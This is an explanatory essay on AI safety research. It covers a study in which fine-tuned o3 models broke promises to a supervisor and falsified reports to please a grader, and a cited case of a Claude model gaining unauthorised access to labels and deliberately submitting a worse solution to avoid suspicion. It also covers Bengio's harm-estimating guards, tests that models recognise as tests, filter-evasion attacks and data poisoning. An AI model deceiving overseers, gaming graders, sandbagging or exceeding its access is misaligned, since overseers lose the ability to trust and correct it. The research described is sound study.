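If a system knows what its developers want and acts against it, giving it more information about their wishes would not correct it. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence of this kind of behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied whether a model follows what it expects its grader to reward, even when this conflicts with what its developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training.

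The two motives usually produce the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while its leadership demanded honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents in which these demands were swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

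| Training stage of OpenAI's o3 | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward task completion | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one run that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it. The researchers found a similar gap when they tested whether the models would falsify regulatory reports.

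The researchers also gave the grader and other authorities conflicting preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the models' average tendency to side with the grader increased during training. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. These results come from a single training run without safety training, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. They are therefore weak evidence about how often released models behave like this.

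Højmark and colleagues did not test any uncertainty estimate, but their figures show why such an estimate could miss the problem. When documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, the entropy of the split between kept and broken promises would be 0.67 nats for the early model and only 0.39 for the late model. The late model would score lower because it broke promises more consistently, even though it broke far more of them. Semantic entropy has the same weakness with consistently wrong answers.

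A deceptive system may also have the right answer and withhold it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Better knowledge of the task would not have prevented this. To catch such behaviour, a monitor has to look for signs of the deception itself, for example in the model's written reasoning or internal activity.

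### Uncertainty in the overseer

The strongest reply is that the overseer, rather than the system, can estimate the uncertainty. Even if an agent is confident in an action, a separate guard can block the action if it rates the risk as too high, without determining whether the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

Yoshua Bengio has developed this idea with several groups of colleagues. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of competing theories of the world that includes the correct one. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the safe course is to use the one that predicts the highest chance of harm, since the correct theory cannot predict a higher one. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the largest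 product.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they give an action a 1%, 2% and 90% chance of causing harm. The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 5.7%, so a guard with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The cautious method instead uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. The products are 0.007, 0.005 and 0.045, so the guard uses the third theory's 90% estimate and blocks the action.

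Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The guarantee requires a prior that gives the correct theory some probability, and it gives no general number for how many observations are enough. A guard whose theories all omit the same danger would be no better than an ensemble with a shared error. Bengio and colleagues also note that an agent could tamper with the evidence, reaching states where the guard records no harm after harm has occurred.

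The guard could itself be misaligned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a predictor trained to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements about the world. Its training data present most text as claims that someone made, so that the predictor treats human goals as facts to explain and does not imitate them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Separate software queries the predictor about possible harms before taking any action.

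The researchers prove, under a set of assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would favour that pattern. The proof does not cover misuse or errors caused by too little data or computation. The researchers also have no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training text. Their design relies mainly on the training process to keep the predictor from developing its own aims, while the predictor's uncertainty makes its harm estimates cautious. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guard a range of harm estimates. The guard would then use the upper end of the range to decide whether to allow an action, refuse it or defer the decision.

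An overseer can also use uncertainty to choose tests. Suppose it gives equal probability to a model being honest and to the model seeking reward. If both kinds of model would behave honestly on an ordinary test, the result would not distinguish them. On a test where lying seems to be rewarded, suppose an honest model would lie 10% of the time and a reward-seeking one 90%. The mutual information between the result and the type of model is then about 0.37 nats, so this test would have a higher BALD score than the ordinary one. Højmark and colleagues created this kind of conflict between honesty and reward by hand.

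This approach works only if the overseer has already thought of the relevant kind of misalignment and the model does not realise it is being tested. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models recognised a choice between users and graders as a test, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Such a model could pass the overseer's test for the wrong reason.

### The group's own statements and later work

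When the Nature paper on semantic entropy appeared in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar said in a Christ Church article that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic", and that much work remained. His description fits the late o3 model's broken promises better than it fits a chatbot that gives a different birthplace each time it is asked.

Since 2023, most of the safety papers listed by OATML have dealt with people who try to misuse or sabotage AI systems. *STACK* attacked a series of filters meant to block catastrophic misuse and got past them 71% of the time on one set of requests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 malicious documents could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. *Deep Ignorance* removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models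 with 6.9 billion weights, which made that knowledge harder to restore later.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* bears more directly on uncertainty. Its attacks hide dangerous information in ordinary variations of wording, using only examples that look harmless and to which a language model assigns high probability. A defence that looks for unusual individual examples cannot detect these attacks, because they stay close to familiar data. A deceptive system might evade a test for unfamiliarity in the same way.

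The new direction shows that the group now treats AI safety as much more than uncertainty estimation, but not that it has turned to misalignment. In a typical case of misuse, a person has the harmful aim and the model does what that person asks. Data poisoning is closer to misalignment because an attacker can plant behaviour that the developers never intended.

The group still publishes on uncertainty. Its 2025 papers include the obstetrics test of semantic entropy and a method that lets a medical question-answering system decline to answer. The reason for the change in emphasis isn't clear from the publication list. Gal's role in founding the British government's Safeguards team could explain much of it, regardless of what the group thinks about uncertainty and misalignment.
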